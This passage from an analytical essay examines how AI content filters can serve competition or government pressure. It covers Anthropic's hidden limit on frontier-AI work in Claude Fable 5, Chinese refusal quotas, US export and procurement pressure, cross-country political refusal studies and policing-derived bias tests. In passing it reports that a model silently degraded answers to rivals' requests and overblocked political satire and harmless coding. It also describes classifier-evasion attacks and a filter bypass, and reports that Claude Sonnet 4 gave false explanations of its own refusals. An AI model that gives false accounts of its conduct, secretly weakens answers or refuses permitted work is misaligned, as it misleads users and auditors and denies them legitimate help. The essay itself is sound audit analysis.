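None of this explains why the limit had to be secret. In a statement that Willison reprinted, Anthropic later argued that a visible safeguard takes longer to make robust because users can probe it. It said an invisible one could be narrower, which let the company release the model quickly with few false positives. The argument has some merit. The essay on silent safeguards describes an attack, published by the UK AI Security Institute, that keeps revising a prompt according to whether a classifier flags it. Hiding the flag deprives the attacker of that signal. But the essay's author also wondered why Anthropic had not hidden its limits on cyberattacks and biology, where a successful evasion could do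 more harm. Perhaps the company had more time to harden those filters, since it had spent months on them before the launch.

### Objections and the reversal

Criticism began within hours, some of it from safety experts who usually side with Anthropic. Goldman (2026) collected several objections in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, thought the policy had strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to excuse monopoly. Jeremy Howard, who leads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic was allowing itself to use its best model for frontier research while promising to sabotage anyone else who tried. Howard's objection is the most relevant to capture because it concerns who was exempt from the policy.

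Other objections were practical. Users who don't know that a filter has acted cannot report its mistakes, so Anthropic would have lost the complaints that had helped it correct earlier classifiers. Anthropic could also have widened the limit without anyone outside the company noticing. The essay's author asked friends who work on AI safety whether their research would trigger the limit, and almost none could tell. Much of that research involves training models, so it is similar to the work Anthropic wanted to hinder.

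Outside evaluators would have had a similar problem. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports fears that academics could no longer benchmark the model. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the testers behind Agents' Last Exam found that Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed alone, compared with 17.6% of those on which Opus visibly took over. They could separate the two groups because the software logged each switch. The log would not have shown a silently weakened answer, so the testers would have recorded it as Fable 5's own failure.

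The hidden limit also seemed inconsistent with another part of the system card, where Anthropic lists undermining research at other AI developers as one way a misaligned model could cause harm.

Late on June 10, a day after the launch, Anthropic announced that flagged requests would now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 and that developers using the API would receive a reason for each refusal. "We made the wrong tradeoff," a spokesperson told Fortune, and apologized. The company warned that the change might produce more false positives while it refined the classifiers. On June 11 it revised the system card and removed the estimate that 0.03% of traffic would be affected, which applied to a limit that no longer exists.

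Nathan Lambert, a researcher on open models, had called the original policy "appalling". In a note he added to Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, he gave Anthropic credit for acting quickly but thought it had not fully restored trust. Willison welcomed the change but wished the company had dropped the whole category.

### What remained in force

Anthropic kept the category and later applied it to more models. Its help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, which also covers Fable 5.1, still lists distributed training and chip design. It now also lists writing kernels (the low-level programs that carry out a model's arithmetic) for "certain non-standard chips". Opus 5.5 has a similar classifier and falls back to Opus 5, which has no such limit.

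Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a guide for developers, lists frontier AI development among the categories in which customers pay for blocked requests, along with biology and the extraction of the model's internal reasoning, which a rival could use for distillation. The company doesn't charge for cybersecurity refusals that arrive before any output. If the block comes partway through an answer, the customer pays for the input and the partial output, whatever the category.

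Fable 5 launched at $10 per million input tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads. At that price, a developer who submitted 200,000 tokens of training code would pay $2 for a refusal. If the request then fell back to Opus, the developer would also pay for that answer, minus a credit for part of the cost of processing the same conversation twice.

The charges for blocked requests are meant to deter attackers, who may need thousands of attempts, while an honest user hits the filter only occasionally. For that reason, as of September 2026, Anthropic charges only in the categories where it measured the lowest false positive rates. This is a sensible way to choose the categories, but the guide doesn't give the rates, so customers can't check them. An operator that earns money from mistaken blocks also has slightly less reason to fix them, and here the customers who pay may be its competitors.

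### A safeguard or protection from competition

Carpenter and Moss's test has three parts. One of them, deliberate action, is easy to establish here because Anthropic wrote the rule. The rule also favors Anthropic, since rivals get a weaker tool for building their models, and the company had confidentially filed to go public just over a week before the launch. Anthropic even calls the limits "competitive use safeguards" in a heading in its system card.

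The argument is therefore about the public interest. One way to define that interest here is that the filter should withhold help that would bring a developer without adequate safeguards closer to having a dangerous model. The hidden limit was a bad way to serve even that purpose because it gave paying users worse answers without their knowledge. Anthropic showed within days that it could impose the restriction openly, and that visible version is harder to judge.

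Some evidence suggests that the filter is meant for safety. The essay on silent safeguards quotes Anthropic's consumer terms, whose ban on building competing products also covers training any AI or machine learning model. A filter that enforced that clause would block far more than chip design and large training systems. It would presumably cover Opus 5 too, but Anthropic restricts only its more capable models, which fits a concern about what they can do. However, a company protecting its lead might also restrict its best tools first, so this evidence only weakly supports the safety explanation.

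Distillation has a clearer connection to harm than help with training code does. A developer who trains a new model on Fable 5's answers may reproduce some of its dangerous abilities and release them without any filter. Anthropic reported earlier large-scale attempts at distillation for competing models in authoritarian countries. Its commercial interest is just as strong here, since distillation copies the product it sells, but it can explain how the harm would occur. For help with training code, it has mostly offered a general worry about speed.

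Anthropic's own measurements do little to support that worry. Before launch, Anthropic tested whether the underlying model could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams. It concluded that the model was not close to replacing Anthropic's senior researchers and had not produced a sustained doubling in the pace of the company's AI progress. It reached the same conclusion about the successor model in September. It had been far less sure about biology at the launch. A model may still speed up rivals without doubling anyone's pace. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, an independent evaluation group's assessment of the February report, raises the possibility of substantial acceleration before AI research is fully automated. That would be a reason for Anthropic to set a lower threshold and publish it.

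*Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on the release, also offers a defense that doesn't depend on safety. It argues that Anthropic may legitimately stop others from using its models to build frontier models, even if the motive is partly competitive. This seems right, since a company has no general duty to help its rivals. But then Anthropic should defend the restriction as a commercial term, because people who tolerate a good deal of overblocking from a filter against bioweapons have no reason to tolerate as much from one that protects market share.

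### Evidence that would separate the two readings

An operator that fears the acceleration of AI development should also worry about its own part in it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* quotes a report in which Anthropic wrote that effectively slowing AI development would "likely be a good thing". Yet the company has used its strongest models extensively in its own research. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the company planned to keep a more powerful internal model unreleased but was not slowing development broadly, even though it saw signs that its models were getting better at automated research.

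This doesn't prove bad faith. Anthropic's stated concern is with developers whose safeguards are weaker than its own, so it can consistently exempt itself if its safeguards are better. By the same reasoning, it should exempt any rival whose safeguards are as good. Its help page for Opus 5 and 5.5 lists a verification program for security professionals and another for life scientists, but none for AI developers. A program that admitted careful competitors would be strong evidence that Anthropic's motive is safety, because a company that wanted only to protect its lead would have no reason to offer one. Failing that, Anthropic could at least admit academic safety researchers, who pose little commercial threat.

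A reviewer could also estimate the harm the filter prevents by measuring how long it would delay a reckless developer. Suppose 30 engineering teams are each asked to build the same system for training a large model. Ten use Fable 5 without the filter and take 12 days on average, ten use Opus 4.8 and take 20, and ten use the best model from a rival company and take 13. The filter would then delay a reckless developer by about one day, because anyone it blocked could switch to the rival's model. If teams using the rival's model took 19 days, the delay would be a week.

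Even a week's delay would not establish the motive, since a delay that makes the world safer also makes Anthropic's lead more valuable. The experiment can show that a category does nothing for safety, but it can't show that safety was the reason for adopting one. Evidence of the motive would have to come from the exemptions and the operator's internal records. A reviewer should ask who first proposed the category and whether that person worked in safety or sales.

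For now, capture is a reasonable suspicion. Concern about acceleration explains fairly well which models Anthropic restricts, but commercial interest better explains who gets an exemption. The exemptions are also the part the company could most easily change.

### Warning signs for a reviewer

A reviewer should be suspicious of a category that matches the operator's terms of service better than it matches a harm. Anthropic's developer guide defines the biology category as requests that could enable biological harm, but it defines the AI development category as requests that could help with "competing AI models", which the company's commercial terms restrict. A reviewer can test such a definition by rewriting it without mentioning competitors or the contract. The AI development definition might become "help with training a model above a stated capability, for a developer without stated safeguards".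 An operator that accepts the new wording has to allow requests from careful rivals and block requests from careless partners. An operator that rejects it should explain what the old wording protected.

Hidden degradation is a more serious sign, because it disables the ordinary ways of finding mistakes. It's hard to detect, but a tester can look for it with paired tasks. Suppose a tester writes 200 programming problems about spreading work across many machines, each in two versions, one for a weather simulation and one for training a language model. The new model solves 160 of the weather versions and 120 of the language-model versions. The language-model versions might just be harder, so the tester gives both sets to an older model with no suspected limit, which solves 130 and 126. The gap has grown from 4 problems to 40. The new model might have improved unevenly for some innocent reason,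 but the tester can now ask the operator to explain a specific result.

Scope that grows without a published reason is easier to spot. When Anthropic narrowed its biology filter in August, it published an account of how the classifier worked and what had changed. On its help page for the Opus models, Anthropic says it extended the biology filter to Opus 5.5 because the model had become more capable. The same page announces the extension of the AI development filter without giving a reason. It is less clear whether the mention of chip kernels is an expansion. Both the June system card and the later help page introduce their lists as examples, so the filter may have covered kernels from the start. A reviewer who saves dated copies of these pages can at least ask the operator whether it did.

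## Checking for government pressure on the filter

Governments can influence a filter too, and they have powers that no competitor has. A state can pass a law on what a model may answer, refuse to buy the model, or withdraw permission to offer it. Officials can also informally pressure a private company to suppress or change speech, for example by phone, which is called jawboning. An investigator should start with laws and contracts because they are usually public, while a phone call may leave no trace.

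### China's quotas for refusing and answering

*Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (Standardization Administration of China, 2025), a national standard, sets numerical requirements that Chinese providers must meet in keeping politically forbidden content out of their models' answers. It took effect in November 2025 and builds on a 2024 technical document, TC260-003. That document already included a keyword library and banks of test questions, according to a translation by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University.

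Under the standard, a tester prepares two banks of at least 500 questions each. The first contains questions the model should refuse, covering 17 kinds of risk, including incitement to subvert state power, harm to the national image and various forms of discrimination. The second contains questions the model should answer, on subjects such as China's political system, its history and its heroic martyrs. The tester then draws at least 300 questions from each bank. The model must refuse at least 95% of those drawn from the first and no more than 5% of those drawn from the second.

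These are limits on the miss rate and the false positive rate. The second limit gives users some protection, since a cautious provider might otherwise refuse all political questions. But the refusal test doesn't measure the quality of answers. A model that repeats the official line about China's political system has answered the question. A critical answer also counts, but it could count against the model in a separate test, which requires at least 90% of sampled answers to be free of all 31 risks listed in the standard. A provider is therefore safest answering political questions in approved terms, and an auditor who counted only refusals wouldn't detect this.

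The 90% requirement applies to what the model produces before any other processing. A provider can't meet it just by putting a keyword filter around an unrestricted model, so it has to train the restrictions in. If the provider then publishes the model for anyone to download, foreign users get the restrictions too.

The standard is formally a recommendation, but its introduction links it to the filing and registration of AI services that could influence public opinion. The translators were unsure how enforceable the stricter measures were, given the fierce competition in Chinese AI.

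Baidu, Alibaba and DeepSeek helped draft the standard, alongside a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. Stigler argued that industries often shape regulation for their own benefit. A large company can easily maintain the required library of at least 10,000 forbidden keywords and update it every week, while a startup may struggle. The list of drafters is a reason to look for capture, but it isn't evidence of capture because it doesn't show who asked for which requirement.

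### The US government as a customer

A government can set terms for the AI it buys even if it doesn't dictate what companies offer the public. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", that requires language models bought by federal agencies to be truthful about facts and to be neutral, nonpartisan tools. Developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that the order gives DEI (diversity, equity and inclusion) as its example of an ideological dogma. Because the order names only one side's dogma, vendors have a strong hint about which answers will cause trouble.

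Russell Vought, the White House budget director, issued the guidance in December 2025 as *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). He dropped the DEI example but told agencies to write both principles into every new contract for a language model. An agency can end the contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. Vendors must at least supply their usage policy, technical documentation, user guides and a way to report biased answers. An agency may also ask what kinds of output the vendor's filters restrict, and whether the vendor has changed the model to comply with another government's rules. Auditors should ask the second question too, and include the US government in it.

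Hickok (2026) criticized the guidance for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. Lax checking makes an agency less likely to punish a vendor for a particular answer. But some pressure remains, because a vendor that can't tell which answers violate the guidance may also avoid answers that comply with it.

The policy is still in force, but agencies now word it differently. The Department of Energy (2026) applied the guidance to its own contracts in May. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, adopted the third version of a contract clause, which took effect on October 19, 2026. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that this version drops the ban on partisan or ideological judgments and requires the vendor to make only "reasonable efforts" to keep the model factual. A day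 later the Pentagon issued contract templates for the original principles, and its memo describes compliance as mandatory. Vought's guidance expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

The GSA clause is worded more gently toward vendors, but it leaves the government a lot of discretion. Officials may run automated tests for bias, "unsolicited ideological content" and other factors the government chooses. They may also suspend use of the model at any time, whereas the June draft allowed suspension only until the vendor had fixed the problem. A suspension would be much harder for a vendor to contest than a claim that it broke a written ban, because officials choose the test and can stop using the product whatever the result.

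American law gives the government more freedom as a buyer than as a regulator, but that freedom has limits. In 2013 the Supreme Court struck down a rule that groups receiving federal money to fight AIDS had to adopt a policy opposing prostitution, because the condition reached beyond the work the government was paying for. By that reasoning, rules about the model an agency uses are easier to defend than rules about what the company offers everyone else. But the two may be the same model. An auditor can check whether the agency's rules affect the public version by asking it the same political questions before and after the company signs a federal contract.

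### The export directive of June 2026

The most forceful American intervention so far came through export controls. On June 12, 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to both models, including those living in the United States. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so the company disabled both models for everyone. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig called this an escalation in the use of export controls.

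The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around part of Fable 5's cybersecurity filter. Anthropic worked with officials and Amazon on a stricter classifier. On June 26 the government let some American organizations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 came back on July 1, after almost three weeks.

Officials gave little public explanation. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, a news summary, the directive cited national security concerns. On June 26, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that negotiations had produced "significant progress" and that the company was committed to working with the government on standards for security assessments. GovConWire reported that Lutnick also used social media to announce the end of the controls. The detailed technical account came from Anthropic, which had an incentive to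 play down the weakness in its product. Anthropic's announcement also reported that the government's own testers agreed that the old and new safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

In that account, the bypass was minor. Anthropic found in tests that several less capable models, including its own Opus 4.8 and some from other companies, could identify the same software flaws. Opus 4.8 was also Fable 5's fallback, so if those tests were right, a user stopped by the new classifier might get much the same help from Opus. The classifier may still have been worthwhile, because it enlarged the filter's safety margin and could catch variations on the technique that would draw out something more dangerous. But it can't have prevented much harm from the specific behavior in the report.

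None of Anthropic's customers could use Fable 5 until July 1, and the new classifier then interrupted harmless coding and debugging more often. Anthropic admitted this but didn't publish the size of the increase. If users sent 2 million harmless coding requests a day, a rise in the share blocked from 1% to 1.5% would mean 10,000 more wrong blocks a day, while a rise from 1% to 1.05% would mean 1,000. Without the real figure, outsiders can't judge whether the tradeoff was sensible.

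The settlement changed what the filter blocked, whereas the directive had restricted who could use the models. Anthropic also promised to give the government early access to future models and their safeguards, provide computing power for government testing, and promptly report serious bypasses. It described some of these commitments as extensions of existing work. Nothing published shows whether officials demanded the new classifier or Anthropic proposed it to get its product back on the market. Either way, the company was bargaining with an agency that could keep its best model off the market.

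The episode shows how quickly one government can get a filter changed, though not that officials acted in bad faith. A government can legitimately worry about AI helping with cyberattacks, and no evidence suggests that these officials wanted to suppress a political view or favor a company. Anthropic afterwards called for a "durable, transparent process" and for rules that apply equally to all leading developers.

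### Where persuasion becomes coercion

The First Amendment restrains the American government, not private companies. Anthropic may refuse to write political satire, and an official may publicly urge it to refuse but may not force it to. The Supreme Court has been deciding cases that fall between urging and forcing for more than sixty years.

*Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963) concerned a commission that Rhode Island had set up to protect young people from corrupting books. The commission sent book distributors lists of titles it found objectionable, thanked them in advance for their cooperation, and reminded them that it could recommend prosecutions, though it couldn't ban or seize anything itself. Police officers then visited distributors to ask what they had done about the listed titles. One large distributor stopped selling them, so their publishers sued. The Supreme Court ruled for the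 publishers because the commission had in effect created a system of censorship without any of the safeguards of a trial. Some of the books were not obscene, so the state could not lawfully have banned them.

*NRA v. Vullo* (2024) applied the same principle to a regulator. Maria Vullo ran New York's Department of Financial Services, which supervises insurers. According to the National Rifle Association, Vullo told executives at the insurance market Lloyd's that the department would overlook unrelated violations if Lloyd's stopped doing business with gun groups. The justices held unanimously that this, if true, would be unconstitutional coercion. They considered the official's wording and tone, her power over the company, whether the company took the message as a threat, and whether the message mentioned consequences. No single factor is decisive. In 2025, however, an appeals court held that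 Vullo was immune from the NRA's claim for damages.

Larkfield, the invented company with the tax assistant, illustrates these factors. Suppose a state tax commissioner wants Larkfield's assistant to stop explaining how to appeal a property tax bill. A speech calling such answers irresponsible would be persuasion, while a threat to investigate Larkfield unless the answers stop would be coercion. The case is harder to classify if the commissioner sends a friendly email asking for "a more careful approach" while deciding whether Larkfield may file returns for its customers. The email contains no threat, but Larkfield's managers know that the commissioner decides on their license. A court would want to know how the managers understood the email, so their internal messages from that week would be important evidence.

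Suppose Larkfield gives in and the filter refuses to help a homeowner with an appeal. The homeowner would probably find it very hard to sue the commissioner because of *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), in which two states and five social media users claimed that federal officials had pressed platforms to remove posts about Covid-19 and elections. The Court held, by six votes to three, that they lacked standing, which is the right to bring a case. Standing requires an injury that the defendant caused and that a court order could fix. These plaintiffs wanted an order against future pressure, so they had to show that a particular platform was likely to restrict one of them soon because of a particular official. But the platforms had their own reasons for removing posts, had begun doing so before many of the contacts with officials, and could have kept their policies even if the contacts had stopped.

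The homeowner has the same problem, because Larkfield's lawyers had worried about liability for bad advice since January, two months before the commissioner's email, and the company might have blocked the question anyway. A social media user at least knows that a post has disappeared, but someone refused by an AI filter usually can't see which rule blocked the request, when the operator added it or who asked for it. Retraining makes a rule's origin even harder to trace, since one new version of a classifier can combine dozens of changes from different sources.

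Larkfield would have a much better chance in court, because the threat was aimed at it. But a company that needs a license may prefer to keep the commissioner happy, even if that harms its users. The users then have the strongest reason to object but are the least able to, unless the operator keeps a record of government requests and lets others see it.

### Whether an AI's answer is protected speech

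These cases all involved human speech. If an AI model's answers are not speech in the constitutional sense, the government could order changes to a filter with far less justification, and the line between persuasion and coercion would matter less.

Volokh, Lemley and Henderson (2023), in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output*, argued that the First Amendment protects a model's answers because of the rights of its makers and users, not any rights of the program itself. Users have an interest in hearing what the model produces and in using it for their own writing. Salib (2024), in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*, replied that nobody is speaking when a model answers, because the developer doesn't know what the answer will be and isn't trying to communicate it. Salib also worried that full protection would make it very hard to regulate models that give dangerous instructions.

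Courts have barely begun to consider whether AI output and AI moderation decisions are protected speech. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, hearing a mother's lawsuit over her son's suicide, declined to hold at that early stage that the Character.AI chatbot's output was speech, but allowed the company to rely on its users' right to receive speech. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a social media case, Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a platform is still making an expressive choice when it lets an AI decide which posts are hateful.

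The users' side of the argument seems the stronger one when the government wants something blocked. Someone who asks for help with a protest flyer intends to speak, and a state that stops the model from helping interferes with that person, whether or not the model's output counts as speech. The argument is weaker for working attack code, which is closer to a tool. Some filters may have a better claim to protection than the answers they block. For example, people chose every exemption in Anthropic's biology rules, while no human chose the words of any particular answer.

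### Restrictions that reach users in other countries

A government's limits on speech can affect people in other countries. The best evidence comes from the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026). The Board independently reviews Meta's content decisions, and a Meta-funded trust pays for it. In March 2026, the Board tested ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI.

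The testers chose five places that actively enforce laws against criticizing the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that don't (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, Britain and the United States). For each place they picked four targets, such as a named leader or the government as a whole. They asked the models for a protest flyer criticizing each target and a satirical limerick about it, repeating every request five times. The models refused 14% of requests about the permissive places and 34% of those about the restrictive ones.

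The testers wrote in English from Australia, where none of these laws apply, and the models ran mostly on servers in the United States. The testers also switched off the cloud providers' extra content filters, so the refusals came from the models themselves. A finished chatbot, which has its own system prompt and classifiers, might give different results.

Claude Sonnet 4 had one of the widest gaps, refusing 16% of requests about permissive places and 59% about restrictive ones. It did not write a flyer against Xi Jinping, the king of Thailand or the Saudi crown prince in any of five attempts. Some of its refusals included the explanation that it doesn't write such flyers about any political leader. That was false, since it wrote all five flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles. A model's explanation of its own refusal is poor evidence of the real cause.

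The Board's percentages for the Google, DeepSeek and OpenAI models should be treated with caution, because those in its text disagree with those in its table on Taiwan, apparently because someone mixed up the names. The 14% average is the same either way. The Board also used only ten places, which it chose by hand. After allowing for differences among models, places and targets, it estimated that the odds of a refusal were 8.6 times as high for the restrictive places, with a plausible range of 2.8 to 27, so the gap is very probably real but its size is uncertain.

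When the Board asked for a yes or no opinion instead, the models declined equally often for both groups of places, at 41%, but the answers they did give differed. Both DeepSeek models always answered that there were no good reasons to protest against the Chinese authorities. Across all three opinion questions, DeepSeek-V3 took the favorable side in all 60 of its answers about China. One would expect this from a model trained to answer in approved terms, but the Board couldn't establish the cause.

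An earlier study found a similar effect with Russia. Urman and Makhortykh (2025), in *The silence of the LLMs*, asked ChatGPT, Microsoft's Bing Chat and Google's Bard (later renamed Gemini) questions in English, Russian and Ukrainian about Vladimir Putin, the Russian opposition, and American and Ukrainian politicians. Bard consistently refused to answer questions about Putin in Russian, even when Google's search engine could supply the answer. Its refusals broadly followed censorship guidelines that came from the Russian authorities, according to leaked data from the Russian company Yandex. Bard was also more likely than the other chatbots to make false claims about opponents of the Russian government.

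A match with a censor's list doesn't prove that Google was following it. During a war, a cautious company might block Russian political questions because its chatbot made too many mistakes about them. Both studies show that people lost access to political criticism, a serious harm in itself, but neither shows that any government asked for the restrictions. The Board had more evidence than some officials who worry about biased AI. *Chilling Political Dissent*, an American Enterprise Institute essay, pointed out that all but one of the Federal Trade Commission's examples of ideologically distorted answers were hypothetical.

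### Telling pressure from other causes

Training data can also explain output that favors a government, without any pressure on the operator. ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026), an Associated Press story about the Board's findings, also describes a study published in *Nature* in May. Researchers asked ChatGPT whether China is a democracy. In English it answered that China is not generally considered one, and in Chinese that it depends on the definition. The researchers concluded that models absorb government influence from non-English text that states have shaped, but found no evidence that any government had deliberately tried to influence chatbots. In such a case no official has contacted the operator, so a search of its correspondence would find no sign of pressure, and the remedy would be different training data.

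Caution about local law may also explain the refusals. Many of those the Board collected mentioned danger to the user or laws against insulting a monarch. An operator may have taught its model not to help people break the law, without considering users who are breaking none, such as a protester in Brisbane. But this doesn't explain the Board's results for Taiwan, which has strong protections for speech. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 47.5% of requests about Taiwan and only 7.5% of those about the other four permissive places. Perhaps the model had learned to avoid contentious subjects, such as Taiwan's relations with China.

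A tester can separate some of these causes with an invented country. Suppose the tester requests 100 flyers against the country's king, then makes another 100 requests that also mention a law against insulting him. If the model refuses 4 of the first group and 50 of the second, it is reacting to the law. If it refuses about 5 in each group but 60 of 100 flyers against the king of Thailand, the cause is specific to Thailand and could be training data or a rule that someone wrote. The tester could then translate the requests about Thailand into several languages. A refusal rate that varies by language suggests training data, though a classifier that works badly in some languages would produce the same pattern.

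Experiments on the answers can't show who asked for a rule, so an investigator needs the operator's records. The investigator should look for a change that came soon after contact with an official, matched what the official wanted, and had no earlier support inside the company. The classifier of June 2026 clearly meets the first condition. It probably meets the second, since the government lifted its controls once Anthropic had built it. Anthropic hasn't published anything that would settle the third, such as a proposal from its safety staff, dated before the directive, to block the same behavior.

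## Separating discrimination from real differences: tests from policing

The obvious test for discriminatory enforcement, comparing how often a filter blocks each group, can easily mislead. Researchers who study traffic stops have faced the same problem for decades. Their tests are also useful for judging filters, provided the assumptions behind them are clear.

### Choosing whom to compare

In *Racial Bias in Motor Vehicle Searches* (2001), the economists Knowles, Persico and Todd examined police searches on I-95 in Maryland. About 18% of the motorists on that road were Black, but Black motorists made up 80% of those the state police searched between January 1995 and September 1996. Traffic studies and police testimony suggested that Black and white motorists drove alike, which makes it less likely that differences in driving explain the gap. But the two groups might still have differed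 in how often they gave officers good grounds for a search.

The right comparison group would be all the drivers who gave officers equally good grounds for a stop, but nobody counts them. Grogger and Ridgeway, in *Testing for Racial Profiling in Traffic Stops*, say that estimating this group is the key problem in testing for profiling. Census figures are a poor substitute, since some people drive far more than others and many drive outside the area where they live. Some researchers have instead used the drivers who were not at fault in two-car crashes, who should be a fairly typical mix of the people on the road.

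A filter raises the same problem. Suppose Larkfield's tax assistant receives 10,000 questions from restaurant owners and 10,000 from teachers, and its filter blocks 400 of the restaurant owners' questions and 100 of the teachers'. If 380 of the restaurant owners' blocked questions were about hiding cash from the tax office, and 40 of the teachers' were about fraud, then the filter wrongly blocked 20 questions from restaurant owners and 60 from teachers. It made three times as many mistakes with teachers, even though it blocked four times as many questions from restaurant owners.

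Analysts often try to fix a bad comparison by adjusting for other differences between the groups. They can adjust for too little, because an officer sees things that no record contains, such as a driver's nervousness. They can also adjust for too much, a problem that *A simple, statistically robust test of discrimination* (Gaebler and Goel, 2025) calls included-variable bias. Suppose Larkfield's classifier wrongly treats the word "cash" as a sign of fraud, and restaurant owners use the word constantly. An auditor who compared only questions that mention cash might find that the filter treats restaurant owners the same as other users, because the adjustment would hide the error.

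### The outcome test

The economist Gary Becker suggested looking at how often decisions turn out to be right. If officers search Black drivers on weaker evidence than they require for white drivers, their searches of Black drivers should find drugs less often. The share of searches that find something is called the hit rate, and an analyst can calculate it without data on the drivers officers didn't search.

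Knowles and colleagues built a model in which this reasoning works exactly. Suppose that carrying drugs is worth *u* to a driver whom nobody searches and costs *j* to one who is caught. If γ is the chance of a search, carrying drugs pays on average when

(1 − γ)*u* − γ*j* > 0,

which means when γ is below *u*/(*u* + *j*). With a gain of $100 and a loss of $900, a driver would carry drugs if the chance of a search was below 10%. Officers, meanwhile, concentrate on whichever kind of driver is most likely to be carrying drugs, and drivers of that kind respond by carrying them less. The process settles when every kind of driver carries drugs at the same rate, which just repays the officer's effort in searching. A prejudiced officer would accept a lower rate for the group he or she dislikes searching less, or enjoys searching more, so unequal hit rates would reveal the prejudice.

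The data covered 1,590 searches on I-95 between January 1995 and January 1999, 63% of them of Black drivers. Officers found drugs in 34% of searches of Black drivers and 32% of searches of white drivers, a difference that chance could easily explain. Knowles and colleagues concluded that the data were consistent with officers who wanted to find drugs and had no prejudice against Black motorists. Officers found drugs in only 11% of searches of Hispanic drivers, which by the same logic suggests prejudice against them.

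Even if the model is right, the outcome test detects only prejudice. An unprejudiced officer might still use race to predict who carries drugs, which economists call statistical discrimination. An innocent Black driver would then face more searches than an innocent white driver who behaved identically. That is discriminatory enforcement, but the test doesn't detect it. Likewise, a filter that treated everyone in a country as suspect because fraud was common there could have equal hit rates across countries while blocking many more of that country's honest users.

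The model also requires drivers to know how likely the police are to search them and to adjust their behavior accordingly. *Using Hit Rate Tests to Test for Racial Bias in Law Enforcement* later extended the test to allow for differences among officers and among drivers, but drivers in that version still respond to the risk of a search. If real drivers don't, the people officers search can differ widely in how likely they are to carry contraband, and the hit rate no longer equals the threshold.

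Suppose officers search anyone who is at least 15% likely to be carrying drugs. They search 100 drivers from group A. Of these, 50 have a 20% chance of carrying drugs and 50 have an 80% chance, so the officers find drugs on 10 + 40 = 50 drivers. They also search 100 drivers from group B, who all have a 20% chance, and find drugs on 20. The hit rates are 50% and 20%, so the outcome test suggests bias against group B, even though the officers applied the same threshold to everyone.

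The test can also miss bias. Suppose officers search 100 drivers from group A, each with a 20% chance of carrying drugs, and the search threshold for that group is still 15%. For group B, officers now search anyone with at least a 10% chance. Of the 100 drivers they search from group B, half have a 10% chance and half have a 30% chance, so they find drugs on 5 + 15 = 20. Both hit rates are 20%, so the test detects no bias, even though officers searched 50 drivers from group B whom they would not have searched if those drivers had been in group A.

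This flaw is called infra-marginality. Discrimination affects people near the officer's threshold for a search, who would not be searched if that threshold were slightly higher. But the hit rate averages over everyone searched, including people far above the threshold.

### Estimating the threshold

In *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016) tried to estimate the thresholds directly. In their model, an officer who stops a driver judges the chance *p* that the driver is carrying contraband, and searches if *p* reaches a threshold *t*, which can differ by race and police department. Among the stopped drivers of each race, *p* follows a beta distribution, a curve whose shape depends on its average and spread. The search rate is the share of these drivers whose *p* reaches *t*, and the hit rate is the average *p* among those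 searched.

Each race in each department therefore has three unknowns (the threshold, the average and the spread) but only two measured rates, and many combinations would fit them. Simoiu and colleagues assumed that a driver's race and the department each have their own effect on the average and the spread, and that these effects combine in the same way everywhere. With *D* departments and *R* races, this reduces the number of unknowns from 3*DR* to

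2(*D* + *R* − 1) + *DR*.

For 100 departments and four races, there are 606 unknowns and 800 measured rates, so the model can estimate the thresholds.

They applied the test to 4.5 million stops by the 100 largest local police departments in North Carolina between 2009 and 2014.

| Driver's race | Search rate | Hit rate | Estimated threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3.1% | 32% | 15% |
| Black | 5.4% | 29% | 7% |
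| Hispanic | 4.1% | 19% | 6% |
| Asian | 1.7% | 26% | 13% |

The hit rates for Black and white drivers are close, but the estimated search thresholds are far apart. In Raleigh, the two tests gave opposite results about which group the police treated worse. Officers there found contraband in 16% of searches of Black drivers and 13% of searches of white drivers, so the outcome test suggested bias against white drivers. The threshold test estimated search thresholds of 6% for Black drivers and 9% for white drivers, which suggested bias against Black drivers. Simoiu and colleagues think the threshold test is right, partly because stops of Black drivers were three times as likely as stops of white drivers to lead to a search prompted by an officer seeing suspected contraband. Such searches usually find contraband, so they would raise the hit rate for Black drivers even if officers also searched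 many other Black drivers on weak evidence.

The gap persisted when the analysis covered only searches for which officers had recorded probable cause, a higher legal standard. The Hispanic threshold rose to 21%, though, compared with 8% for the Black threshold and 40% for the white one. When the test compared days of the week, where there should be no difference, it found little. But the records didn't show what officers expected to find. If they searched more readily for cocaine than for marijuana and suspected cocaine more often in one group, the thresholds would differ for a reason other than race.

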